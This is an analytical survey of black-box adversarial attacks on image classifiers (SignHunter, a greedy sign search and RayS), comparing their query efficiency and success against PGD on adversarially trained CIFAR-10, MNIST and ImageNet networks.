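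When the 30% of values with the largest slopes had the correct signs and the rest had random ones, about 70% of the images fooled each of the three networks. A linear loss would help explain why so few correct signs could be enough. The random signs would cancel out on average, so the expected gain would come from the correct ones. If the slopes also followed a bell curve around zero, the largest 30% would supply about 58% of the gain from the full pattern, compared with 30% for a random 30% of the values.

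SignHunter's block flips favour the values with the largest slopes, even though the algorithm has no information about which values those are. This happens because a block's score depends on the sum of its slopes. In a block with slopes 3 and −1, the better shared sign is the one that is right for the 3.

All three networks in this test had ordinary training, and the limits on how much the attack could change each pixel were generous: 0.3 of the brightness range on MNIST, 12 of 255 levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 of the range on ImageNet. The test explains why SignHunter could be fast on such networks, but it does not measure how many signs an attacker needs against a hardened network.

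### Results on ordinary networks

The main experiments also used networks with ordinary training. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compared SignHunter with three attacks that estimate the gradient from random queries. NES averages many random probes, ZO-SignSGD steps along the sign of such an estimate, and Bandits reuses information across neighbouring pixels and from one step to the next. Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives each attack's failure rate within the perturbation box and, in brackets, its average number of queries when it succeeded.

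| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 0% (11) | 7% (121) | 2% (579) |
| ZO-SignSGD | 63% (157) | 37% (161) | 23% (1,055) |
| NES | 63% (235) | 37% (313) | 26% (1,536) |
| Bandits | 68% (328) | 95% (432) | 7% (1,010) |

On average, SignHunter succeeded long before it would have finished a full pass. On MNIST, it fooled the network on all 1,000 images, trying an average of about a dozen of the 2^784 corners per image.

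Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report that SignHunter had 3.8 times fewer failures and used 2.5 times fewer queries than the earlier attacks combined. The first figure compares average failure rates over six settings, which were 9.5% for SignHunter and 36% for the best rival in each setting. SignHunter did less well in the three settings that limit the Euclidean length of the change instead of the change to each pixel. On ImageNet under that limit, it failed on 23% of images, compared with 11% for Bandits.

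The Euclidean limit removes the advantage of changing every pixel. On MNIST the limit was 3, which would let an attacker change ten pixels by about 0.9 each. SignHunter has to spread the change evenly over all 784 pixels, so each changes by only about 0.1, a third of what the per-pixel limit allowed. The success of sign patterns in the main table therefore depends partly on the per-pixel limit, which favors changing every pixel.

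Unlike SignHunter, the rival attacks have settings to tune, and poor settings may also have put them at a disadvantage. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that the published settings performed poorly in their set-up, so they tuned the attacks on an artificial loss function and invited other researchers to supply better settings. Bandits failed on 95% of the CIFAR-10 images but only 7% of the ImageNet images, which suggests that its settings suited ImageNet much better.

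### The two challenge networks

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly took hardened targets from two public contests. In *MNIST Challenge* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues released the training code and architecture of an adversarially trained network but kept its weights secret. They did the same for a second network in *CIFAR10 Challenge* (2017). Contestants had to submit altered copies of the 10,000 test images without querying the secret network, so they could use only transfer attacks. Later that year the organisers closed this part of both contests, released the weights and opened new leaderboards for white-box attacks on the same networks.

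Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran SignHunter on the released networks in 2019, using only loss values from up to 5,000 queries per image. The table combines their results with those from the leaderboards. Cross-entropy is the loss for FGSM, both kinds of PGD run, and SignHunter's main experiments.

| Attack | Use of the target network, per image | Accuracy, MNIST (ε = 0.3) | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (ε = 8) |
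|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 gradient | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| Best submitted transfer attack | None | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| PGD, one run | 100 gradients (MNIST) or 20 (CIFAR-10) | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| SignHunter | Up to 5,000 loss values | 91.47% | 47.16% |
| PGD with random restarts | 5,000 gradients (MNIST) or 200 (CIFAR-10) | 89.62% | 45.21% |
| Best white-box attack by February 2019 | Gradients | 88.56% | 44.71% |

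Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly quote slightly different figures for PGD with restarts. Their MNIST figure, 89.71%, matches the leaderboard entry for PGD on the CW loss. Their CIFAR-10 figure, 45.71%, is half a percentage point above the leaderboard's and may be a misprint. With either set of figures, PGD with restarts is stronger than SignHunter on both networks.

SignHunter reduced the classifiers' accuracy further than any transfer attack submitted to the contests, by 16 points on CIFAR-10 and just over one on MNIST. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly point out that the submitted attacks did not query the target. This difference could explain much of the CIFAR-10 gap, since FGSM beat the best transfer attack by almost eight points with just one gradient from the target. The result is therefore weak evidence that searching over signs works better than searching over continuous changes.

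White-box PGD is a better comparison for SignHunter, because both attacks adapt to the target and can use the same loss. On CIFAR-10, SignHunter and a single 20-step PGD run differ by 0.12 percentage points, or 12 images out of 10,000. Switching PGD from cross-entropy to the CW loss changes its result by more than that, to 47.76%, so the choice of loss mattered more here than the choice of attack.

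SignHunter used an average of 569 queries when it succeeded and all 5,000 when it failed, or roughly 2,700 per image overall, while PGD needed 20 gradients. Even if each gradient counts as several queries, PGD reached the same accuracy with a small fraction of the computation. SignHunter's advantage is that it doesn't need access to the model's weights.

The CIFAR-10 result partly answers the question about corners. A full pass over 3,072 values takes more than 6,000 queries, so SignHunter never finished one, and every candidate it tried was a corner of the box. Accuracy was 8.4 points lower under SignHunter than under FGSM, which tries only one corner, so at least 8.4% of the test images have an adversarial example at a corner other than the one FGSM picks.

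PGD can stop anywhere in the box, but one run gained only 8.5 points over FGSM. On this network, an attacker could get almost all of that improvement without leaving the corners. The best white-box attack beat SignHunter by 2.5 points. Those extra images may have adversarial examples only inside the box, or at corners that SignHunter did not reach in 5,000 queries, but we can't tell which from the accuracy figures.

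These figures also show that SignHunter did more than recover the signs of the gradient, since perfect recovery would have led to the same corner as FGSM and an accuracy of about 55.55%. SignHunter compares losses a full ε away from the image, so it can respond to curvature that the gradient at the image does not capture.

On MNIST, SignHunter beat a single 100-step PGD run by about one point, but 50 random restarts improved PGD by 2.9 points and put it well ahead. Both attacks then had the same allowance of 5,000 evaluations per image, although each of PGD's evaluations was a gradient. Athalye and colleagues described a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one as a symptom of gradient masking, but here the single PGD run's weakness came largely from its starting point.

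Attacks on the white-box leaderboard kept improving after SignHunter's results appeared. The best one listed when the leaderboard closed, from August 2021, reduced MNIST accuracy to 88.00%. Square Attack, another search that needs no gradients, reduced it to 88.25% in January 2020, lower than the accuracy under PGD with 50 restarts. SignHunter's failure to beat the best gradient attacks in 2019 therefore applies to SignHunter at 5,000 queries and does not extend to every search over signs.

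The target networks are also dated. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for hardened networks, lists CIFAR-10 models from 2024 with robust accuracy around 68 or 69%, more than 20 points above the challenge network. SignHunter's figures compare it with PGD on an early adversarially trained network, and the gap between the two attacks could differ on a stronger one.

In the abstract of the version published in 2020, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly again claim to have surpassed all attacks submitted to the two challenges. They give no accuracy figures there for the hardened networks and do not mention that white-box attacks did better.

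### When the probes leave the corners

After SignHunter finishes a pass, it starts again with the corner it reached as its new centre, still using steps of ε. If a pixel is now at +ε, a plus sign would move it outside the box, so the attack clips it back to +ε. A minus sign returns it to its original brightness, since reaching −ε would take a step of 2ε. In the second pass, each pixel can therefore only keep its change or lose it, and most candidates are no longer corners.

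Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly noticed that the average loss on the MNIST challenge dipped about every 2n queries. They suspected that the candidates inside the box caused the dips, and proposed steps of 2ε to fix this but did not try them.

The algorithm as printed could also cause a dip in a simpler way. Each pass keeps its first flip, however low the loss, because it has no earlier score to compare with. If a new pass starts from all plus, its first query is all minus, which returns every pixel at +ε to its original brightness. This discards a large part of the perturbation built up so far, and later queries have to raise the loss again. Longer steps would keep the candidates at corners, but they would not prevent this unless the search also carried over the best score from the previous pass.

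An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 5,000 queries allow at least two full passes, and some of the adversarial examples may lie inside the box. But successful attacks took 233 queries on average, so at most 15% of them can have needed over 2n = 1,568 queries, because a larger share would have raised the average above 233. Therefore, at least 85% of the adversarial examples SignHunter found for this network were at corners of the box.

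Using only signs also causes problems when the best point lies in the interior. In a small separate experiment, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used SignHunter with a fixed step to approach a random target point in up to 100,000 dimensions. It was faster than NES and ZO-SignSGD at first, but then began to oscillate around the target. They attributed this to every value having to move by plus or minus one step at each update, with no option to stay unchanged. PGD with a fixed step has a similar difficulty near a peak.

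### An ImageNet network trained against transfer attacks

ImageNet had no matching challenge, so the third target was a network with ensemble adversarial training, a defence that Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues introduced in 2017. The defence is meant to protect a network against transfer attacks by training it on adversarial examples computed on other networks as well as on itself.

The defence did well against the attacks it was designed for. The network misclassified 24.2% of ImageNet images without an attack and 33.4% under the strongest of a series of transfer attacks that included a 20-step PGD. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran SignHunter on 10,000 random validation images with ε at 0.0625, a sixteenth of the brightness range. The network's error rate on those images was 26.73% without an attack, 40.61% after 20 queries and 90.75% after 1,000.

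Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly call the last figure a 90% evasion rate on their code page, *Flipping Sign Bits is All You Need to Craft Black-Box Adversarial Examples*. That rate includes images the network misclassified without an attack. Of the images the network had classified correctly, SignHunter fooled it on about 87%, which is still a severe loss of accuracy.

The attack cannot have recovered the gradient's signs one by one. The network takes 268,203 values as input, and 1,000 queries are only enough to reduce the blocks to about 524 values each, somewhat more than half a row of pixels. Suppose that all slopes had the same size and their signs were random. The best shared sign for a block of k values would then capture on average a fraction

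√( 2 / (πk) )

of the gain available on a linear loss. For k = 524 this is 3.5%. After 20 queries, when the smallest complete set of blocks has about 33,500 values in each, it is less than half a percent.

An attack that captured so little of the linear gain would probably not add 14 points of error in 20 queries and 64 points in 1,000. Neighbouring slopes on this network may have had the same sign far more often than chance, which would let a large block gain much more. The network may also have responded to broad bands of lighter and darker pixels in ways that its gradient at the original image did not predict. In either case, the attack's success probably depended on the blocks as well as the restriction to plus and minus ε.

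Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report no white-box attack on this network, so we cannot tell how much of the damage required a search over signs and how much any attack with access to the network could have done. If white-box PGD had also raised the error to around 90%, the explanation would be that the defence protected only against perturbations made for other networks. If PGD had failed, SignHunter's success would have been strong evidence of gradient masking.

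The result showed that the defence's protection did not extend to an attacker with 1,000 queries. It did not refute the defence's original claim, which concerned transfer attacks. For networks with PGD adversarial training, the relevant evidence comes from the two challenges, where SignHunter did not beat PGD with restarts.

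## A greedy search over signs that matched PGD on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, SignHunter only matched a single PGD run. The greedy search that Moon and colleagues published the same year did slightly better. It fooled a network trained with PGD adversarial training on 48.0% of the test images, compared with 47.2% for white-box PGD.

Like SignHunter, the attack needs only loss values and assigns plus or minus ε to blocks of pixels. It measures how much changing each block would increase the loss and changes the block with the largest increase first, whereas SignHunter follows a fixed order.

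### Corners as sets of blocks

Moon and colleagues describe a corner by the set S of blocks that have moved by +ε, with all other blocks at −ε. They write F(S) for the loss at that corner and look for the set with the highest F. The marginal gain of a block e is the rise in loss when it moves from −ε to +ε:

Δ(e | S) = F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S).

An attacker who already knows F(S) can measure a gain with one query.

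Greedy insertion starts from the empty set, adds the block with the largest gain, remeasures the remaining gains, and repeats until none is positive. Greedy deletion then removes blocks from S as long as a removal raises the loss. Finally, the attack compares the result with the opposite corner, where every sign is reversed, and keeps the one with the higher loss.

Picking the largest gain avoids some dead ends. On the four-node square from the MaxCut example, inserting any node into the empty set adds two crossing edges. Inserting one of its neighbours next would add none, while inserting the opposite node would add two more. The greedy search therefore picks the opposite node and reaches the best pattern, which has four crossing edges, whereas SignHunter's fixed order led to a pattern with two.

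Measuring every gain again after each insertion would take about 14,000 queries for 192 blocks, half of which end up in S. Moon and colleagues use a shortcut from 1978 called lazy evaluation. Suppose three blocks start with gains of 5, 3 and 1. After adding the first block, the search measures only the second again. If its gain is now 2.5, that exceeds the third block's old gain of 1, so the search adds the second block without measuring the third. In the best case, this reduces the 14,000 queries to about 290. The shortcut makes the same choices as the full procedure if gains can only fall as the set grows.

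The attack works from coarse blocks to fine ones. On CIFAR-10, it starts with squares of 4 by 4 pixels in a single colour channel, which gives the 192 blocks. After one round of insertion and deletion, it splits each block into four smaller ones that keep its sign, then repeats the round with 768 blocks and finally with all 3,072 values. It also handles the blocks in batches of 64, so it can start changing the image before it has measured every gain.

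The median successful attack on CIFAR-10 took 356 queries. The first round, which uses 4-by-4 blocks, takes at least 384 if half the blocks end up in S: 192 for the initial gains, 96 to confirm the insertions and 96 to check for deletions. A typical attack therefore probably succeeded while the blocks were still 4-by-4. There are 2^192 patterns of such blocks, a tiny fraction of the box's corners.

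### Submodularity, and a loss without it

A set function is submodular if adding an element to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set inside the larger one. Formally, for any sets A ⊆ B and any element e outside B,

Δ(e | A) ≥ Δ(e | B).

Lazy evaluation requires this property of diminishing returns, which also guarantees that greedy methods come within some fraction of the best possible value.

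Moon and colleagues show with a two-pixel example that F need not be submodular. Their loss is

L(x) = log(1 + e^(x₁ + x₂)),

the cross-entropy of a linear classifier with two classes, with x at (0, 0) and ε = 1. Moving the second pixel from −1 to +1 raises the loss by 0.57 while the first pixel is at −1, but by 1.43 once the first pixel is at +1. The gain grows with the set.

The quadratic loss from earlier shows how common such cases are. The gain from switching pixel i was 2ε(gᵢ + Σ Hᵢⱼsⱼ), which changes by 4ε²Hᵢⱼ when another pixel j moves from −ε to +ε. F is therefore submodular exactly when no off-diagonal entry of the Hessian is positive. For a two-class linear classifier, Hᵢⱼ is positive whenever pixels i and j have weights of the same sign, so many pairs violate the condition even in this simple model.

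Lazy evaluation can then go wrong. In the two-pixel example, the search would still use the old gain of 0.57 for the second pixel after the actual gain had risen to 1.43, so it might add a third pixel with a gain of 0.6 instead. It might also stop too early because the old gains are negative.

The approximation bound allows for such violations. Let C be the best set, V the set of all blocks, and S a set that no single insertion or deletion can improve. If F is never negative, which adding a constant can ensure, then

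2F(S) + F(V∖S) ≥ F(C) + ξλ.

The number λ measures the worst departure from submodularity. It is the smallest value, over all pairs of elements and starting sets, of the sum of the two elements' separate gains minus their gain when added together. In the two-pixel example, the separate gains from the empty set add up to 1.13 and the joint gain is 2, so λ is at most −0.87. If the function is submodular, λ is zero and the bound guarantees that either S or the opposite corner has at least a third of the best corner's loss.

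The penalty is severe because ξ counts pairs. If S and C each contain half of the 192 blocks and share half of their members, ξ is 9,168. A λ of just −0.001 would then subtract about 9 from the right-hand side. Cross-entropy loss reaches 9 only when the network's probability for the true class falls to about 0.0001, so the bound would usually guarantee nothing. To save queries in the experiments, Moon and colleagues also allowed only one round of insertion and deletion per block size, so a single further change might still have improved the resulting set.

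Adversarially trained networks have a flatter loss, which is a better reason to expect the greedy search to work. When the loss is flatter, the gain from changing one block's sign depends less on the other blocks, whatever the signs of the Hessian's entries.

Moon and colleagues also tested the search on the adversarially trained network with 100 CIFAR-10 images. Greedy insertion alone generally reached a loss comparable to PGD's. Local search, which alternates insertion and deletion, reached a slightly higher loss.

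### Where PGD's perturbations end up

Moon and colleagues based their case for searching only corners partly on the results of running PGD. When they ran it to convergence on the same network with ε = 8, most of the changes to pixel values were at the two extremes, −8 and +8. They found a similar pattern on ImageNet.

They give no percentage, and a distribution over pixel values is weak evidence of how many whole images ended at corners. If 95% of an image's 3,072 values were at an extreme, about 150 would still lie between the extremes.

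The step rule also pushes pixels towards the extremes. The CIFAR-10 comparison used steps of size 2, so eight steps in the same direction take a pixel to the edge from any starting point, however small its gradient. The pattern shows that most gradient signs were stable late in the run, but not how much each pixel affects the loss. The Frank-Wolfe runs of Tsiligkaridis and Roberts are firmer evidence that gradients on robust networks point towards corners.

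### Estimating a gradient from queries

Moon and colleagues compared their search with two attacks that imitate PGD without access to gradients. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, introduced the NES attack, named after natural evolution strategies. It draws random directions u₁, …, uₘ, measures the loss a small distance σ along each one and the same distance backwards, and averages:

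ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) · Σ ( L(x + σuₖ) − L(x − σuₖ) ) · uₖ.

It then takes a PGD step along the sign of ĝ. The estimate's noise comes from the choice of directions, because each pair of queries measures the slope along only one. Suppose the attack uses 100 queries to measure 50 directions for a CIFAR-10 image whose gradient entries all have the same magnitude. About 55% of the signs in ĝ will be right, and on a linear loss the step will gain about a tenth of what a step along the true gradient's signs would gain. Using more queries per step reduces the noise but leaves fewer steps.

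A follow-up, *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018), proved that NES is almost equivalent to least squares, the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Its Bandits attack improves on NES by using two things an attacker does know. Gradients at successive steps are similar, so the attack carries one running estimate forward and corrects it with two queries at a time. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values, so the attack estimates one value per tile of pixels. On an ImageNet network with ordinary training, these changes reduced the failure rate from 22.2% for NES to 4.6%.

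Both attacks require tuning the distance between probes, the step size for the image and the amount of averaging. These settings interact, and their best values depend on the network and on ε. The greedy search has only one setting, the size of its first blocks. When Moon and colleagues varied the settings on ImageNet, the greedy search's results changed less than those of Bandits.

### The comparison on the hardened network

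In their code release, *parsimonious blackbox attack* (2019), Moon and colleagues identify their target as the public adversarially trained network from the CIFAR-10 challenge. Madry and colleagues trained this network separately from the contest network that SignHunter attacked. Moon and colleagues chose 1,000 random images that the public network classified correctly, set ε to 8, and allowed each black-box attack 20,000 queries per image. PGD took 20 steps of size 2.

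| Attack | Images fooled | Average queries when successful | Average queries on images that NES fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 2,872 |
| Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 520 |
| Greedy search | 48.0% | 1,261 | 247 |
| White-box PGD | 47.2% | 20 gradients | |

The last column is the fairer measure of speed, because an attack that also succeeds on difficult images has a higher average in the column before it. On the images where NES succeeded, the greedy search needed less than a tenth as many queries as NES and about half as many as Bandits.

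Poor tuning probably does not explain the whole gap. Moon and colleagues searched a grid of 135 combinations of settings for each of NES and Bandits. The grids may have been too narrow, since the chosen image step size was the largest tried for both attacks, as was the chosen momentum for NES. But Bandits still did far better here than in Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's CIFAR-10 test, even though this network was adversarially trained and ε was smaller.

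The result also does not show that the greedy search did better because it was restricted to signs. NES already moves the image by the signs of its estimate. Bandits, which still estimates gradients, beat NES by 9.1 percentage points, and the greedy search beat Bandits by 9.4. *NATTACK* (2019), a black-box attack that learns a continuous distribution of perturbations, also did much better than NES against a range of defences. The blocks, the order of the changes and the reuse of earlier queries may all have mattered as much as the restriction to signs.

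### Eight images in a thousand

The greedy search fooled the network on 480 of 1,000 images, and PGD fooled it on 472. At that sample size, a success rate near 48% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, twice the difference between the attacks. If the attacks had been tested on separate random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3.6 to +5.2 points.

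That calculation is too pessimistic if both attacks ran on the same images, as the set-up implies. Images on which both attacks succeed or both fail are no evidence of which attack is stronger. A paired test such as McNemar's uses only the images on which exactly one attack succeeds, and checks whether the split between the attacks is more uneven than coin flips would produce.

The totals don't show how many images each attack succeeded on where the other failed, and different splits could produce the same eight-image lead. If the greedy search succeeded on ten images that PGD missed, and PGD succeeded on two that the search missed, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 11 and 3 the p-value would be 0.06, and with 38 and 30 it would be about 0.4. Moon and colleagues report no results for individual images, so nobody can run the test from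 the published figures.

The lead over Bandits is 94 images, which is statistically significant regardless of how many images both attacks fooled. In the worst case for the test, where the two attacks fooled entirely different images, the p-value would still be below 0.002.

Given the totals on the shared sample, PGD must have missed at least eight images that have an adversarial example at a corner of the box. The 20-step run therefore overestimated the network's robustness on this sample by at least 0.8 points. Corners may be a better place to search, or 20 steps from one starting point may just have been too few.

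Moon and colleagues report no restarts for PGD, and the two attacks had very unequal computing budgets. If every failed attack used its full 20,000 queries, the greedy search averaged about 11,000 loss evaluations per image, compared with 20 gradients for PGD. Their PGD run was not unusually weak, since the figures Mądry and colleagues published for 20 steps correspond to a success rate of 47.5%.

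### What better gradient attacks achieved

Croce and Hein (2020) later found, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, that the loss in fixed-step PGD levels off after a few steps, so running it for longer barely helps. Their Auto-PGD starts with steps of size 2ε. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. When attacking the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues on 1,000 test images, Auto-PGD reached a higher average loss than PGD with momentum at any of seven fixed step sizes.

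They also ran Auto-PGD on all 10,000 test images. Their entry for the network lists a previously reported accuracy of 47.04%, which matches the leaderboard's result for 20-step PGD on the contest network, so they probably tested that network rather than the public one that Moon and colleagues attacked. The table converts accuracies into success rates on correctly classified images, using the 87.14% accuracy that Croce and Hein measured without an attack.

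| Gradient attack | Accuracy | Correctly classified images fooled |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% | 46.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 random restarts | 45.21% | 48.1% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, 100 steps | 44.75% | 48.6% |
| Auto-PGD aimed at each of nine wrong classes, 100 steps each | 44.28% | 49.2% |

Ten restarts raised PGD's success rate by 2.1 points, and one run of Auto-PGD raised it by 2.6. The greedy search beat PGD by 0.8 points on the public network. If restarts or better step sizes helped about as much there, PGD would have overtaken the greedy search with 100 or 200 gradients per image. Better starting points can help too. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) chose PGD's starting points to vary the network's outputs instead of changing pixels at random, and reported that this made PGD stronger than the best existing attacks on robust models.

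The comparison between the greedy search and Auto-PGD is indirect because they were run on different networks. A direct test would run both on the same weights. The evidence so far supports a clear win for the greedy search over the two attacks that estimate gradients, but at most a marginal win over one short run of an attack that uses true gradients.

Moon and colleagues' own ImageNet results also argue against a general advantage over gradients. On a network with ordinary training and a limit of 10,000 queries, they measured the following success rates:

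| ε (share of the brightness range) | Bandits | Greedy search | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 94.9% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.03 | 91.3% | 95.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 72.4% | 81.3% | 99.5% |

As ε shrank, the greedy search pulled further ahead of Bandits but fell further behind PGD. The ImageNet attacker had about one query for every 27 input values, while the CIFAR-10 attacker had more than six queries per value. PGD needed only 20 gradients in either case, so the small images and generous query limit probably helped the search nearly match PGD on CIFAR-10.

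## Five CIFAR-10 defences attacked by both kinds of search

SignHunter and the greedy search had been compared with white-box PGD on only one kind of hardened network, the kind Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD. Other groups soon published defences that prepare the training images differently and claimed higher robust accuracy. In *RayS*, Chen and Gu (2020) attacked three of these newer defences and two established ones with PGD, SignHunter, Square Attack and their own sign-pattern search. Their search left accuracy as much as 28 percentage points lower than PGD did on the newer networks, but it did slightly worse than PGD on the established ones.

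### Looking for the nearest boundary

RayS is a hard-label attack, so it has no loss values to compare. It compares distances instead. Suppose an attacker picks a sign for every pixel value and moves all the values by the same amount t in those directions. As t grows, the image travels along a ray that reaches a corner of the perturbation box at t = ε. For a sign pattern s, let

t(s) = the smallest t at which the network misclassifies x + t·s.

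RayS searches for the sign pattern s with the smallest distance t(s) and succeeds if that distance is at most ε. Chen and Gu restrict the search to sign patterns partly because Moon and colleagues had found that PGD's perturbations mostly end at corners.

RayS looks for the sign pattern with the nearest decision boundary, and SignHunter looks for the one with the highest score, D(s), which is the rise in loss per unit of distance. These goals can differ only when the loss is nonlinear. For a linear example, suppose the slopes for four pixels are (3, −1, 2, −2) and the network misclassifies the image once the margin loss has risen by 16. A pattern with a positive score then reaches the boundary at a distance of t(s) = 16/D(s). The pattern + − + − has the highest score, 8, so it also has the nearest boundary, at a distance of 2.

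RayS flips signs in the same order as SignHunter, from the whole pattern down to small blocks. After each flip, it queries the network once along the new ray, at the best distance found so far. If the network still gives the right class there, RayS undoes the flip. If the class is wrong, the new ray must cross the boundary at or before that distance, and RayS locates the crossing by binary search. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it by a factor of about 1,000.

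Suppose the current pattern in the four-pixel example is + + − −, which reaches the boundary at a distance of 8. Flipping the first sign lowers the loss, so the quick check rejects it after one query. Flipping the second sign shortens the distance to 4, and flipping the third shortens it to 2. Flipping the fourth would move the boundary back to 4, so a check at distance 2 rejects that flip too.

Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, RayS ends at a pattern that no single flip can improve. The proof assumes that the quick check never misses a nearer boundary. The check can miss one if the network misclassifies the image at a short distance but classifies it correctly again further out, as in the earlier one-pixel example, where the loss peaked halfway to the corner. A pattern that no single flip can improve may also be far from the best one, as in the four-node square.

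On networks with ordinary training, RayS did much better than earlier hard-label attacks. With 10,000 queries per image and ε at 0.05 of the brightness range, it fooled an ImageNet network on 99.8% of images, compared with 36.0% for the best of three rivals. The restriction to signs may not explain the whole gap, because the rivals were designed mainly for limits on the Euclidean length of the change. White-box PGD fooled the same network on every image.

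### Average decision boundary distance

RayS can return a distance even for images on which it needs a perturbation larger than ε. Chen and Gu average these distances over all test images to get the average decision boundary distance (ADBD). It is meant to be the average distance from an image to the nearest point where the network's prediction changes, measured by the largest change to any pixel value. PGD, SignHunter and Square Attack can't supply this figure because they look for errors within one fixed ε. The average size of successful perturbations can't replace it, since that average leaves out images on which the attack failed and depends on the chosen ε.

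An ADBD figure depends heavily on the attack used to measure it. For one adversarially trained network, RayS gives 0.038 of the brightness range, or about 10 of 255 levels. Two other hard-label attacks, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, give 0.060 and 0.202 for the same network. As with robust accuracy, the lowest figure is the most informative, and a comparison between networks should use the same attack on each.

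### What the five networks trained on

One of the two established networks used standard PGD adversarial training, and the other used TRADES, which minimises a weighted sum of the error on clean images and the error under attack.

SENSE, short for sensible adversarial training, limits how far the training attack may go. Chen and Gu describe it as stopping the attack on a training image once it succeeds. In *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, its developers, Kim and Wang (2022), define a sensible adversarial example as the worst change in the box that does not cross the decision boundary of the Bayes classifier, which always picks the most probable class. Nobody knows that classifier for real photographs, so their algorithm truncates the training loss instead.

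By design, sensible training gives up some robustness near the boundary to keep accuracy on clean images high. In one of Kim and Wang's examples, two classes fill the left and right halves of a square with sides of length 1. If the right-hand class supplies 60% of the points and ε is 0.1, ordinary robust training moves the boundary left by 0.1. This misclassifies 8% of the points without an attack and 16% under the worst attack. Sensible training leaves the boundary in the middle, which misclassifies no points without an attack but 20% under the worst attack.

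Feature Scattering, introduced in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019), perturbs training images without using their labels. This is meant to prevent label leaking, in which a perturbation is so closely tied to the true class that the network can learn to read the class from it. The method starts each image in a batch at a random point in its box, then moves the images so that their features, the network's internal description of them, differ as much as possible from those of the originals. It measures this difference with an optimal transport distance, the smallest total distance between matched features over all ways of matching the two sets. The network then trains on the moved images with their correct labels.

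Feature Scattering takes steps of size ε along the sign of a gradient, clipping the result to the box after each step. A single step from a random starting point leaves about half the pixel values at an edge, so training already includes many perturbations close to corners. However, these are not the perturbations that raise the classification loss most. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their method departs from the usual min-max formulation.

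The last defence is Zhang and Xu's Adversarial Interpolation. According to Chen and Gu, it uses an interpolation scheme to generate adversarial labels as well as adversarial images, and trains the network on the resulting pairs.

### Results that follow the loss

Chen and Gu used 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images, with ε set to 0.031 of the brightness range, just under 8 levels. All five networks were WideResNets, a common image-classifier design. PGD took 100 steps of 0.007, and the query limit was 40,000 per image. SignHunter used cross-entropy loss, and Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches, used margin loss. The figures are accuracies in percent.

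| Training method | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | SignHunter, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | Square Attack, margin loss | RayS, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.4 | 50.6 | 50.9 | 51.5 | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| TRADES | 85.4 | 56.3 | 56.1 | 55.3 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| SENSE | 91.9 | 60.1 | 61.9 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 42.5 |
| Feature Scattering | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 44.5 |
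| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.0 | 75.3 | 73.6 | 68.9 | 69.0 | 46.9 |

Apart from RayS, attacks with the same loss got similar results, whether they followed gradients or searched over signs. On Feature Scattering, PGD and SignHunter differ by 3.1 points with cross-entropy, and PGD and Square Attack differ by 0.5 points with margin loss. But changing PGD's loss from cross-entropy to margin lowers accuracy by 15.6 points. Across all five networks, switching between a gradient attack and a sign search with the same loss changes accuracy by 1.0 point on average, while switching the loss within either kind of attack changes it by 4.8 points.

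SignHunter and Square Attack differ in more than their loss, so comparing these two sign searches is a weaker test of the loss's effect than comparing the two PGD runs. The PGD runs used the same number and size of steps, and on the three newer networks margin loss still lowered accuracy by 2.2, 15.6 and 6.4 points more than cross-entropy did. Chen and Gu also noticed the grouping and concluded that results depended on the attack's loss.

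The choice of loss mattered much less on the established networks. Among the four attacks that use a loss, the best and worst differed by 2.1 points for standard adversarial training and 1.0 for TRADES. With 1,000 images, differences this small may be mostly noise. RayS was 3.4 points behind the best attack on the first network and 2.0 behind on the second, which is good for an attack that uses only labels.

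RayS left accuracy on the newer networks 15.4, 10.3 and 22.0 points lower than the best of the other four attacks did. Chen and Gu emphasise a larger gap of 28 points between RayS and PGD with cross-entropy loss. For Feature Scattering, switching PGD to margin loss removes more than half of the gap between RayS and 100-step PGD.

### Distance as the objective

Chen and Gu attribute RayS's success on these networks partly to its objective. A loss-maximising attack has to choose between images that the network still classifies correctly, and the loss may rank them badly. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.5 on each of two images. On the first, a single wrong class has a probability of 0.45, while on the second, all nine wrong classes have about 0.06 each. The cross-entropy loss is the same for both, although the first image is much closer to being misclassified. RayS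 instead compares points on the decision boundary, where the one nearer the original image is always better.

Margin loss does differ between those two images, which may help explain why it beat cross-entropy on all three newer networks. But RayS beat margin loss too. Chen and Gu say similar examples exist for margin loss but don't give one.

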